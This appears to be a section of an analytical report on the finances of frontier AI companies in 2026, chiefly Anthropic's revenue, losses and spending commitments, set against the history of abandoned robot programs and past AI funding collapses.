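
### Frontier AI and the five features

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6. Among companies devoted to building these models, Anthropic, which is preparing to list its shares, has published the most detailed financial accounts.

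| Feature | Robot programs that ended | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Little or none, except AIBO and Pepper | $17 billion in one quarter at Anthropic |
| Share of the budget | About 1% of research at Honda | Nearly everything at Anthropic |
| Publicity | The main purpose of QRIO and ASIMO | A side benefit |
| Cheaper route | Usually available | Cheaper models, which rivals also sell |
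| Rivals | Did not save any program | Can take customers at once |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). No robot program in the record came close to that growth. It meant Anthropic could pay for most of its work from sales, whereas Aldebaran depended on an owner who stopped paying.

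Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The main causes were expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges and pay in shares, its operating margin was 15%. Most of the reported net loss of $23.3 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes it had issued.

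The bigger worry is Anthropic's spending commitments, which total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

If Anthropic spread the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year. Its revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so it would have to grow to afford this. Another quarter of 47% growth would raise revenue to about $100 billion a year. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about 20 months of such payments with no revenue. Its plan can therefore survive a bad year but probably not a long halt in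 growth.

Some of the spending would be easy to cut. Anthropic rents data-center capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Payments from December 2026 onward total about $37.5 billion, but Anthropic would owe roughly a tenth of that if it gave notice immediately. By contrast, Anthropic's lease on a data-center site in Kentucky lasts 20 years.

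OpenAI dropped Sora and other side projects while it was losing billions of dollars a quarter, but it kept releasing new versions of its main model. Sora resembled the robot programs in that it was one project among several and the company had a more promising route to the same goal. An AI company that runs short of money is therefore likely to cut its side projects long before its main models.

### What could cut frontier AI spending

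**The most direct threat is that customers stop buying more**, because the long commitments assume growth. The closest robot example is SoftBank's Pepper, which sold quickly at launch but had few renewals. AI companies will learn about weak demand much sooner than SoftBank did, because many of their customers can cut their use within days. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has already slowed from 144% to 47%, but even the lower rate would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

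Companies would have less reason to build the next expensive AI model if customers decided that a small, cheap one was good enough. Price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or roughly a tenth. Cheaper models may attract enough extra use to make up for the lower prices, as they did for Anthropic that quarter. OpenAI's robot team was no longer kept separate for a similar reason, after a general model did much of what specialist models could do.

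**Spending can end across a whole field, not just at one company, when investors and lenders withdraw together.** The robot record has only small examples of this, such as Anki, a toy robot maker that closed when its last funding round fell through. AI companies are more closely tied to one another. One company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, so it has a strong reason to help Anthropic through a bad year. But if Anthropic could not pay, the loss would spread to its suppliers, and their lenders might then refuse money to other AI companies.

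AI funding has collapsed twice before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain withdrew most of its support soon afterward. The American defense agency DARPA also cut several AI projects in the 1970s. A few government agencies paid for most AI research at the time, so a few officials could end it. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists, but in 1987 the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed, partly because cheaper ordinary machines could do the same work. Today's AI companies have paying customers and many more funders, which makes a collapse like that of the 1970s unlikely. The 1987 collapse is a closer comparison because expert systems also had paying customers.

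**Governments impose restrictions.** The ban on foreign robots shows how quickly this can happen, but it moved spending toward American makers without reducing the total. Chan reports that the United States was also considering controls on the use of Chinese open-source AI models, which could have the same effect. A limit on how powerful a model any company may train would be different because it would apply to every rival at once, so no company would lose customers by obeying it.

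A serious accident is less likely to stop AI spending than robot spending. Honda never found a good answer to what would happen if ASIMO fell on a child, and that worry helped keep the robot out of homes. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that a chatbot's mistake stays on a screen, where a person decides whether to act on it. This difference shrinks as companies let AI programs send payments, change software or control machines without asking anyone first. An accident could also lead customers, investors and governments to pull back in the same month, although the history of robot programs doesn't show how large it would have to be.
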